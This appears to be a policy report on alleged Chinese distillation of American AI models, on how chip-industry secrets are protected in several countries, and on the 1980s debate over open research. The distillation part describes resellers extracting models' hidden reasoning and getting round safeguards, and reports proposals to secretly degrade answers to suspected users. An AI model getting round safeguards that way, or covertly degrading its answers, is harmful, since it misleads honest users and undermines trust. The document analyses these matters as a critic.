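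The agencies broadened the public case beyond one company's customers. They list the American models that several of the companies allegedly used and the skills those companies wanted, such as software engineering for Moonshot and customer-service dialogue for Alibaba. They don't give the number of exchanges for each company or technical evidence that would let a reader confirm who was behind an account. A footnote to the charges against DeepSeek cites DeepSeek's technical report as the source of its stated training cost.

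Much of the list could have come from the American companies, whose logs would record which model answered which questions but not what happened to the answers afterwards. The agencies assert that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but they do not explain whether they have a source inside Moonshot or inferred this from the timing and subject of the questions.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and note that R1 came out in early 2025. But the teacher models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have helped to train the original R1. They might have contributed to later versions, but in that case readers can learn less from the advisory than it seems about the model that made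 DeepSeek famous. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b as a teacher for Moonshot, although it is an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download.

In their most serious charge against Beijing, the agencies judge that the campaigns took place "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. The agencies do not say that the government ordered the campaigns. The published text contains no evidence for their judgement, which could rest on intercepts or on the reasonable assumption that Chinese officials follow their leading AI companies closely.

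Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. On that day, each account would have averaged about 850 exchanges, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026) reported a total of nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns.

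DeepSeek's traffic also grew, from the 150,000 exchanges reported in February to 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary office work rather than distillation. The agencies say MiniMax's staff used Claude to write internal software, and Anthropic says Alibaba used it to build training infrastructure. Both uses would still break Anthropic's rules.

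Anthropic accused seven labs and the agencies accused six, with five labs on both lists. The other two on Anthropic's list were Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies also named StepFun, so they probably had evidence from sources other than Anthropic, though those sources might all have been other American companies.

### What agencies can add

An agency can compare reports from several victims, which is especially useful when a reseller spreads a lab's questions over Claude, GPT and Gemini. The agency may notice that the accounts at all three companies appeared in the same week and slowed down at the same moment. The agencies want AI developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare such signs routinely. Anthropic already shares some with other labs and with the authorities.

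Secret sources may also reveal which lab is paying a reseller, or which model the data was used to train. If a service learned which model a lab planned to copy next, it could warn the model's owner before the querying began.

The agencies put no restriction on sharing their advisory, which means distillers can read it. But a small aggregator in Singapore with no security clearance can also read it and check its own customers, which it couldn't do with a classified warning.

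A public finding can also prepare the way for penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) proposes escalating gradually, using the Entity List, new sanctions under the president's emergency economic powers, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It also reports that, a day before the White House memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions and require the government to assess such campaigns and publish the names of those responsible.

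An Entity List entry would be a poor tool against this kind of copying, because it does not close a reseller's accounts. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and, if the agencies are right, went on to distil billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026.

### Detection, altered answers and honest users

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs the agencies recommend watching for, though honest customers can also show most of them.

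| Warning sign | An honest customer who might show it |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | A firm whose automated systems work overnight |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its limit | A student with a thesis due on Friday |
| Many accounts that behave alike | A university class doing the same exercise |
| Sudden changes in identifying details | A traveller who connects through a privacy service |
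| Company-scale volume on a personal subscription | An independent researcher testing the model |

These signs would probably have exposed the Alibaba operation at its peak, but not Moonshot's six queries a day. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks. These checks make closed accounts slower to replace, but they turn away people who lack the right documents or who, like dissidents, have good reasons not to show them.

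Some of the suggested responses are harder to defend. A company that suspects distillation can vary its answers, shorten the reasoning or introduce stylistic inconsistencies. It can also switch the customer to a weaker model without notice. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, the agencies say, it can alter the answers without telling the customer. If the company is wrong about the customer, a researcher may publish test results for a model she never used, and a programmer may waste time looking for an error the company caused.

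A similar plan by Anthropic had already drawn objections. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to subtly degrade answers for anyone who seemed to be developing advanced language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and others objected that it would ruin honest comparisons between models. The next day, Anthropic said it would instead openly move such users to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's plan depended on the subject of a question, while the agencies' advice depends on signs of distillation, but both would do the same harm to someone wrongly suspected.

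Secret changes might also affect honest users more than distillers. The agencies acknowledge that the Chinese companies detect countermeasures with sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers. A lab can put the same question through several accounts and discard the odd answers, which a student with one account can't do.

### Measures since September

The companies have mostly concentrated on protecting the hidden reasoning. Anthropic said on 12 October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had introduced a filter that recognises extraction attempts and made it harder to move reasoning between accounts. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude relies on. Anthropic also banned tens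 of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours.

These measures affect some honest customers. Developers had to update their software, and the filter can block up to one legitimate request in a thousand. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where it considers its filters that accurate, so an honest customer will occasionally pay for a refusal. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

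Anthropic measured the reduction of 90 to 99 per cent itself, and a company can count only the extraction it detects. The figure covers only reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, and that it expects the contest with distillers to be permanent.

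OpenAI later reported a larger improvement. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers can still move to whichever provider has the weakest protection. Anthropic says Zhipu did this on a small scale, switching from Fable 5 to an older Claude model and another lab's model when the safeguards spoiled Zhipu's results.

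The government has done less in public. The advisory led to no Entity List entries in its first eleven weeks. Commerce had long paused adding companies to the list, and resumed only when it added Megaspeed.

### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

American officials call this kind of copying malicious extraction, and companies call it an attack. These labels fit some of the alleged conduct better than the rest. Anthropic says the resellers used false identities and stolen payment methods, which would be fraud regardless of how they used the accounts. But a customer who pays legitimately and trains a rival model on the answers has mainly broken the terms of service. The usual remedy is to close the account. Suing is difficult because it was the reseller that accepted the terms, and the lab behind it may be beyond the reach of an American court.

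Other legal claims are uncertain. A company would struggle to call its model's ordinary answers trade secrets when it sells them to anyone who pays. It has a better argument when someone uses deception to extract reasoning that the company hides. Copyright probably won't help much, because American law protects only the work of human authors.

The accused can also point to what American companies do. CyberScoop notes that distillation is common in the industry and that American developers face copyright suits themselves. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one (Lichtenberg, 2026). The South China Morning Post, cited by Tom's Hardware, claims that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids the use it complains of. The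 charge of a double standard is more convincing as a criticism of how AI companies treat authors than as a defence of using false accounts.

China has rejected the allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. Its commerce ministry credits the country's own research for the industry's progress, as it did when it objected to the sanctions over Ding. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims.

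### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development work. Scale is good evidence that the companies value the data, but it doesn't show how good their models would be without it. Anthropic makes the more cautious claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

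The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens of output, a typical price for a strong model in 2025, ten billion tokens would have cost DeepSeek only $150,000. The main cost missing from its figure is the much larger sum that the American companies spent on building the models that produced the data.

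Distillation is most useful for catching up with a model that already exists. It probably helps explain how quickly Chinese labs match new skills in American models, such as running long programming tasks. It explains less about how efficiently those labs use their chips, because a model's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it. RAND's researchers also credit DeepSeek with improved algorithms of its own.

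The new defences offer a rough test of how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation. If distillation is at its core and Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are right, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. If they keep pace, Chinese labs may have other strengths, or they may be relying on bought conversations, weaker providers and the nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic has already counted. Labs that can save months of work through distillation will keep looking for ways around the defences, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive.

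## How services outside the United States protect chip and AI firms

American agencies can warn American labs about distillation, but they have much less influence over the foreign companies that make AI hardware. TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan, using machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both South Korean, hold more than 80 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors need, according to The Korea Times' *'Honey trap': Nvidia spy scandal puts Korea on alert* (2026). Each firm depends mainly on its own country's security services, and those services have quite different powers.

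| Place | Main service | Who investigates a theft |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service (NIS) | The police, since January 2024; the NIS passes them intelligence |
| Taiwan | Investigation Bureau of the Justice Ministry | The bureau, under the direction of prosecutors |
| Netherlands | AIVD (civilian) and MIVD (military) | Police and prosecutors, who can act on an official report from either service |
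| Britain | MI5 | The police; MI5 mainly gives firms advice |
| China | Ministry of State Security (MSS) | The ministry itself, which can detain suspects |

### South Korea's leak counts

South Korean law includes industrial leaks in the counterintelligence duties of the National Intelligence Service (NIS), so the country has unusually regular figures on them. The NIS detected 107 leaks of industrial technology to other countries between 2021 and 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Chips accounted for 40 of them and displays for 21. In 31 cases, the leak involved "national core technology", the government's label for knowledge whose loss would harm national security or the economy.

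The yearly totals barely changed, at 22, 20, 23, 23 and 19, according to 서울신문's *中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026). KBS World's *Hàn Quốc phát hiện 99 vụ cố ý làm rò rỉ* (April 2022) reported an earlier five-year count of 99 cases, only 17 of which concerned chips. Chip cases have therefore more than doubled, while the five-year total has hardly changed. Thieves may have turned to chips, or the NIS may have started looking harder for chip cases, but the counts don't show which. In 2022 the NIS also said its detections had prevented losses of about 22 trillion won ($18 billion). That figure came from the affected companies, which had little reason to keep their estimates low.

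The police, who keep a separate count, uncovered 179 technology leaks in 2025, 45.5 per cent more than the year before, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to over half of Korea's outbound technology leaks last year* (2026). Only 33 of the leaks involved another country, and China was the destination in 18 of those. The NIS counted 19 leaks abroad for the same year, so the two bodies evidently count different things, and neither figure is a good estimate of how much technology leaks in total.

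Current or former employees were responsible for 148 of the 179 police cases. Small and medium-sized firms were the victims in 155, but nearly all firms are small, so the count alone doesn't show that small firms are the weak point. Korean commentators conclude that they are, and may be right. The NIS counted large companies as the victims in 33 of its 107 cases. There are few large companies, so any one of them is probably much more likely to lose technology abroad than any one small supplier.

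### The memory-chip cases

Several of the best-known Korean cases involve ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to three quarters of Korea’s chip tech leaks* describes how an employee of Mujin Electronics, which supplied SK hynix with cleaning equipment, walked into an SK hynix plant in March 2019 with a USB drive in his sock. He captured images of the production settings from the control screen of a running machine. The material, including 15 core cleaning recipes, was emailed to a CXMT employee. Mujin later sold CXMT seven cleaning machines it had developed jointly with SK hynix, although SK hynix had refused consent.

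The employee received a suspended eight-month sentence. A Mujin vice president, who had led the effort to recruit Korean engineers and gather technical information, received 18 months in prison.

Such terms are typical. The newspaper analysed the rulings in all 24 semiconductor leak cases of the past 20 years, which involved 90 defendants. Courts sent 44 to prison and gave another 44 suspended sentences. The average prison term was about two years and seven months, and only three people got more than five years. Eighteen of the cases had links to China.

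A former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon received the longest sentence, seven years, for leaking the company's 18-nanometre DRAM technology for CXMT's use. 서울신문 reports that a former Samsung manager was sentenced to six years and four months and fined 200 million won after a retrial in April 2026 over the same technology. He may be a second defendant, or Jeon after an appeal.

Investigators sometimes intervene earlier. In May 2025, police at Incheon airport arrested a former employee of a chip-materials supplier as he allegedly tried to take HBM packaging technology to China. In October, they froze 380 million won in assets belonging to a man who allegedly ran an unregistered job agency that placed Korean chip workers with a Chinese company. Brokers are useful targets because each one deals with many engineers, who usually move only once.

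### Who should investigate?

Until January 2024, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) could investigate espionage itself. Parliament moved that power to the police after scandals in which the agency had fabricated evidence and interfered in politics. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea faces pressure to close counterintelligence gaps* quotes a former intelligence official who says investigations lose time because the police take over cases they did not start. The newspaper also describes a case in which the new system worked. The NIS found a lead and worked on it with the police, and in August 2026 prosecutors indicted a former member of a Chinese signals intelligence unit for allegedly intercepting the communications of Korean and American fighter jets.

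Retired spies have an interest in recovering their old service's powers, and they have published no figures on cases the police lost. But responsibility is fragmented. The industry ministry decides what counts as core technology, regional police units investigate, and a new military agency, set up in August 2026, covers the defence industry. On 18 September the NIS brought 22 agencies together to discuss closer coordination.

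### Taiwan and the 2-nanometre leak

Chinese companies need permission to do business in Taiwan, so one that recruits engineers there without it breaks the law even if nothing has been stolen. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau uses this rule against front companies, which lets it prosecute the hiring without proving what an engineer later told a new employer. In March 2025 the bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese firms for illegal recruitment. They included SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had allegedly hired through a local company that posed as a Samoan investment.

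In Taiwan's most important recent case, which did not involve Chinese recruiters, Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local arm of a Japanese equipment maker that supplies TSMC. From August 2023 he asked two old acquaintances still at TSMC to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unwitting colleague's account to log in to a database he could not access himself, then photographed the files and sent them on.

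The pictures covered TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. Chen Li-ming worked for Tokyo Electron, which supplies equipment to TSMC. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win more orders for TSMC's newest production lines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

TSMC found the leak itself and reported it on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors conducted searches and detained suspects later that month, then filed charges in August. On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and the other two TSMC engineers to three and two. An employee of Tokyo Electron Taiwan received a suspended ten-month sentence. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees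 receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). The case took just under 13 months from TSMC's report to the Supreme Court's ruling. Linwei Ding, who took files from Google, was sentenced about two and a half years after his arrest and received less than a year.

The difference comes partly from how the two laws define the crime. American prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant to benefit a foreign state, and failed to convince the judge. Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, protects a list of key technologies that includes processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). Using secrets about these technologies abroad is an offence even without a link to a foreign government. This makes convictions easier, but it also means that a man who wanted to sell etching machines can get a sentence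 that many countries would reserve for a spy.

Employers can be liable too. The court fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise Chen properly, after investigators found TSMC's secrets in the company's cloud storage. It offered to suspend the fine if the company paid NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. The risk of such a fine gives companies a good reason to ask new recruits, as soon as they start, whether they have brought a former employer's secrets.

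### The Dutch services and ASML

For the Dutch services, ASML is in effect the one company whose loss of secrets could shift the balance in chipmaking. The services cannot arrest anyone. Their main formal tool is an official report that prosecutors, ministries or mayors can act on. AIVD (2026) counts 93 of these reports for 2025, 20 more than the year before. They cover every kind of threat, and at least 11 concerned jihadist violence, so the total does not show how many concerned chips.

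The AIVD says that in 2025 it and the MIVD again disrupted several attempts to acquire Dutch knowledge or technology. Their investigations also uncovered disguised investments, evasion of export restrictions and the theft of company secrets, partly by hacking. The service names no companies in these cases, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. The Chinese government denies acting illegally to pursue its economic interests, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch facing biggest security threat in decades, intelligence agency says*.

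The Dutch intelligence service AIVD says that foreign states turn more often to covert methods as the Netherlands and the European Union block more legal but unwanted purchases of technology. This observation applies well beyond the Netherlands. Better export controls would then give counterintelligence services more work, and a rise in detected espionage could be a sign that the controls are having an effect.

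MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) estimates that the Dutch services and others detect only a limited part of Chinese cyber operations against Dutch interests. It says China's offensive cyber abilities probably match those of the United States. It also describes several teams within one Chinese military unit competing to find flaws in the same type of edge device (a router or firewall that connects a company's network to the internet). AIVD and MIVD warned in October 2026 that Chinese knowledge of these devices could lead to a sharp rise in espionage, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD warn of growing Chinese cyberattacks* (2026).

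The AIVD found spyware called FlowCloud on the phones and other devices of people who had travelled to China for work, and then published guidance for such trips. An ASML engineer who services machines in China, for example, could use it without contacting the AIVD.

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, went further in a government-funded study. It rated the chip industry at "very high" risk of Chinese interference, above shipping and aerospace, and called for stricter vetting of staff at sites such as ASML (James, 2026, *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*). The study treats interference as a lasting, systemic threat (Hsiao, 2026, *Dutch report frames Chinese interference in chips, ports and aerospace*). Stricter vetting would produce the same false alarms as in American labs.

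Court cases against former ASML staff are rare. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. ASML had disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had misappropriated data, but no comparable public trial followed. Since 2025, a broader espionage law has made intelligence activities for a foreign state a crime, which could help Dutch prosecutors when an employee has passed on information that no sanction covers.

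### Britain's advice to start-ups

Britain has many young AI and chip-design companies that might become valuable, but no equivalent of TSMC or ASML. MI5 can't arrest people, and it works with business mostly through the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of MI5 that publishes, under its own name, advice that an MI5 officer might otherwise give only in private.

Its main product for young technology firms is the guidance *Secure Innovation*. In October 2023 the domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, endorsed common principles at a meeting in California. A year later all five countries published versions of the guidance, advising founders to learn who might want their technology, then to secure their working environment, products, partnerships and growth. This means making one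 senior person responsible for security, listing the few assets whose loss would ruin the company, and checking who is behind an investor before sharing source code.

The shared guidance is sensible and inexpensive, and it covers investments and partnerships, through which a company can legally give away its technology. It also means that a start-up with offices in London and Toronto gets the same advice in both places. But the guidance is voluntary, and there is little public evidence on how many firms follow it or whether those that do lose less technology. Download counts wouldn't show whether it works, because the founders who read security advice were probably careful already. A start-up with six months of money left may also accept a dubious investor if it has no other.

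The British approach depends on firms having reasons to listen to the intelligence services. Ken McCallum, then MI5's director general, said at the 2023 meeting that suspected Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Most of those people presumably ignored the approaches.

### China's protection of its own technology

The MSS does much of the same work for Chinese companies. It publishes warnings, watches foreigners and looks for employees who leak. China also has more to guard than it did a few years ago. Domestic chipmakers now supply 41 per cent of its AI processor market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

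Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that in June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) warned developers about services that resell access to foreign AI models, citing leaks of private data and illicit trading in that data. Anthropic calls such reselling a channel for copying Claude. In *2026*, a summary of the ministry's views, the translator Cowhig (2026) writes that the MSS also sees AI as a possible tool of espionage against China and a danger to Communist Party rule. The Dutch and British advice has no close parallel to the concern about Party rule.

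Beijing also restricts travel. By May 2026, officials had told some leading AI researchers, founders and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval to go abroad. This account comes from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which cites unnamed people. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Some engineers previously only had to report their trips. In 2025, the authorities reportedly advised AI leaders to avoid the United States.

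China tightened its travel rules on 15 September by introducing exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later, Antipov (2026) reported in *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи* that the approval requirement for AI specialists now extended to their families. Researchers are much less likely to accept a job in California if their children have to stay behind.

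The American licence rule for people who help make advanced chips in China has the same aim. But it restricts the work an American engineer may do for a Chinese factory, not whether he may leave the country, and he can read the rule and challenge it in court. Chinese engineers apparently learn that they are on a list when someone tells them. China's policy may also backfire by prompting ambitious people to go abroad before they become important enough to keep. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China now looked like a "one way" journey.

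China also controls technology exports. In 2020, as Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In 2026 it told Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. While it investigated, it reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. The AIVD notes that Beijing also answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Such restrictions give China a means of pressure that the Soviet Union never had over CoCom's members.

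Chinese officials make similar accusations against the United States. In December 2024 China's national computer emergency centre said American intelligence had hacked two Chinese technology companies to steal trade secrets. This is about as hard to verify as the American accusations, because the evidence that would prove it is mostly secret. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, and cited American proposals to make chips report their location. Nvidia denied having built any backdoors. The summons shows that China sees location checks in imported chips as a security risk.

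CXMT recruited a former Samsung specialist in 2016. State security officers in Hefei arrested the engineer in December 2023 for allegedly leaking chip information to South Korea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s spy agency considered sensitive intelligence swap to free detained chip engineer*. The engineer had apparently noticed Korean technology arriving in China and told the NIS. From South Korea's perspective, the engineer was a witness to theft, but to China this looks like spying on an employer for a foreign intelligence service, which every country in this section would also investigate.

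### How services share leads, and what stops them

A service that passes a lead to a foreign partner normally bars the partner from sharing it with anyone else, including police or a court, without permission. This protects the source, but it also means the partner's investigators often have to find their own evidence.

Dutch law requires the AIVD and MIVD to assess each foreign partner service on its democratic oversight, respect for human rights, reliability, powers and data protection. The AIVD says it also considers what it gets in return, so a service with little to offer can expect less from it. Countries facing the same attacker can also issue joint public warnings. In the summer of 2025, the Dutch services joined many others in warning about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into telecoms companies. Public warnings reach small firms that intelligence officers don't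 visit, but this one came after the group had worked unnoticed for nearly two years.

Differences between national laws hinder cooperation even when partners trust each other. A recruiter who hires without a permit can be breaking the law in Taiwan but not in the Netherlands. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, which affected its role in the Megaspeed inquiry. The NIS must now pass leads it receives from abroad to the Korean police, and may need a second permission from whoever supplied them to do so.

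Allies are also competitors. The Taiwanese court punished the local arm of a Japanese company, although Japan is one of Taiwan's closest partners. In June 2026 a Dutch member of parliament asked the government about a report that the United States had accused ASML of selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology to China, according to a briefing note from the Dutch foreign ministry (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026). ASML's most advanced machines use EUV light, and the Netherlands has refused to license their sale to China since 2019. A government that hears such a charge has to judge whether it is based on intelligence or meant to pressure the country into giving up sales, a question Japan got wrong in the Toshiba Machine case.

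Keeping a secret from an ally can put the ally's firms at risk. Jensen Huang met the chairmen of Samsung and SK hynix several times, and US officials never warned him that they suspected Alice Huang. Yoo Seong-ok, a retired NIS official, told The Korea Times that Jensen Huang could have mentioned those meetings to her without thinking. Yoo offered no evidence that this happened. But if the American suspicions were correct, Samsung and SK hynix faced a risk they could have reduced had someone told them.

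The NIS considered giving China information about a third country's undercover operatives in exchange for the engineer held in Hefei. It dropped the idea early and never offered the deal, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's sources, who say no American or Japanese operative was involved. Such a report can still damage trust, because partners may wonder what the NIS would trade next time. The United States has restricted some intelligence sharing with Seoul, though the NIS attributes this to a minister's public remark about a North Korean nuclear site and says that exchanges have increased overall.

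Countries on the smuggling routes have the least reason to help. A data centre brings Malaysia investment and jobs, while stopping a diverted server mostly benefits the United States. American pressure can give these countries more reason to cooperate. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips, after Washington had threatened tighter limits on what the country could buy. The rule gives Malaysian customs legal grounds to inspect a shipment that a foreign service has flagged. Officials must still be willing to inspect it, and Singapore's experience with Megaspeed suggests they may also need records that the country asking for help is reluctant to share.

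## Where the line between open and protected research is drawn

South Korea and Taiwan punish people who take secrets from chip companies. But scientists publish much valuable knowledge that foreign states can read as easily as anyone else. American law mostly does not restrict published research. The policy behind it dates from the early 1980s, when intelligence officials wanted to see some scientific papers before publication and scientists objected.

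### The cryptography dispute

In the 1970s, university mathematicians and computer scientists began designing powerful new ways to encrypt messages. This worried the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A foreign government could adopt a published method that the NSA couldn't break, or learn from a paper that its own codes were weak and replace them.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes an early clash in 1977. The IEEE, an engineers' society, was preparing a symposium on cryptography when a member, Joseph Meyer, warned it that the talks might break arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The society went ahead, and some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman,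 who directed the NSA until 1981, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

Patent law gave the government a stronger tool. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders that year after public protests.

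The NSA also had a say in research grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, that openly publishing the results of two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, could seriously harm national security. It suggested that the two researchers, who co-invented the RSA encryption system, approach the NSA about funding. The NSF funded both proposals anyway. It required Adleman to submit any potentially secret results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to those terms and negotiated its own.

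A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Instead, it proposed that the NSA invite authors to send the agency their papers when they submitted them to a journal. Authors would be free to ignore the agency's advice. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

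By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns over two, which it settled with the authors. Those figures suggest that the system burdened researchers little, but they don't count any sensitive papers the NSA never saw. In *What price security?* (1983), the physicist Dale Corson said he believed that some researchers had declined to take part. The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough that might do serious damage if it were published.

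### Inman's warning to scientists

By January 1982 Inman was deputy director of the CIA, and he wanted a system like the one for cryptography in other fields. He argued for this in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and then in a magazine. *Classifying Science* (Inman, 1982) proposed that reviewers consider possible harm to the country both before research began and before publication. The proposal covered fields including computer hardware and software, lasers, manufacturing methods and crop forecasts. Inman warned that without such an arrangement, a damaging leak might prompt the government to overreact.

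Inman accused scientists of inconsistency. Academics routinely accepted limits on publishing trade secrets when they took corporate money, and he did not see why national security should count for less. He also argued that officials could seldom explain in public why information was dangerous, because the explanation was often more sensitive than the information itself. Congress could examine such claims in private.

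William Carey, the executive officer of the AAAS, replied in the same magazine. He expected CIA staff to search proposals for key words and impose secrecy on whatever they found. He also thought they misunderstood how science advances, because one researcher's clue often becomes useful only when combined with another's. But he accepted that nuclear weapons research had to be secret from the start, and said the government could ask Congress to treat cryptography the same way.

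Carey did not directly answer the point about corporate money. One difference is that a professor can turn down a company's grant, whereas Inman's review might have covered scientists who took no government money.

The argument became more urgent that August, when the Pentagon forced the withdrawal of nearly 150 papers from an optics conference in San Diego, days before it opened. Corson blamed such incidents partly on confusion over how export rules applied to academics.

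### What the Corson panel found

Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was then chairing a National Academies panel on the question. Its 19 members included university presidents, technology executives and a former director of the NSA, and all had clearance to read secret evidence. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, the panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American military technology, but found that "very little" of it came from universities and open scientific communication.

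Six members with the highest clearances had studied the intelligence in more detail. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) cited an official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70 per cent of the militarily useful acquisitions. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and only a very small share from exchanges of scientists and students. Inman gave the Senate much the same figures in *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), four months after his warning to scientists.

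The 70 per cent figure shows who collected the material but not how much of it was secret, because the Soviet services also collected open material. The Pentagon later reported that about 90 per cent of the documents the Soviets gathered were unclassified. Published information was therefore a larger part of what they collected than "very little" suggests, though the number of documents doesn't measure how much harm they did.

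Deutch and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was limited. Intelligence agencies had given priority to larger leaks and had not looked specifically at open science, which partly explained the lack of known losses there. Some officials thought it suspicious if a Soviet visitor spent too much time in the library, although most American researchers would have met the same criterion. But every militarily important loss that the agencies had traced came from outside universities and open exchange. The panel was probably right that open science was a minor route, even if nobody could measure the harm precisely.

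The panel wanted all university research to be free of restrictions unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon finds a use.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- It would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

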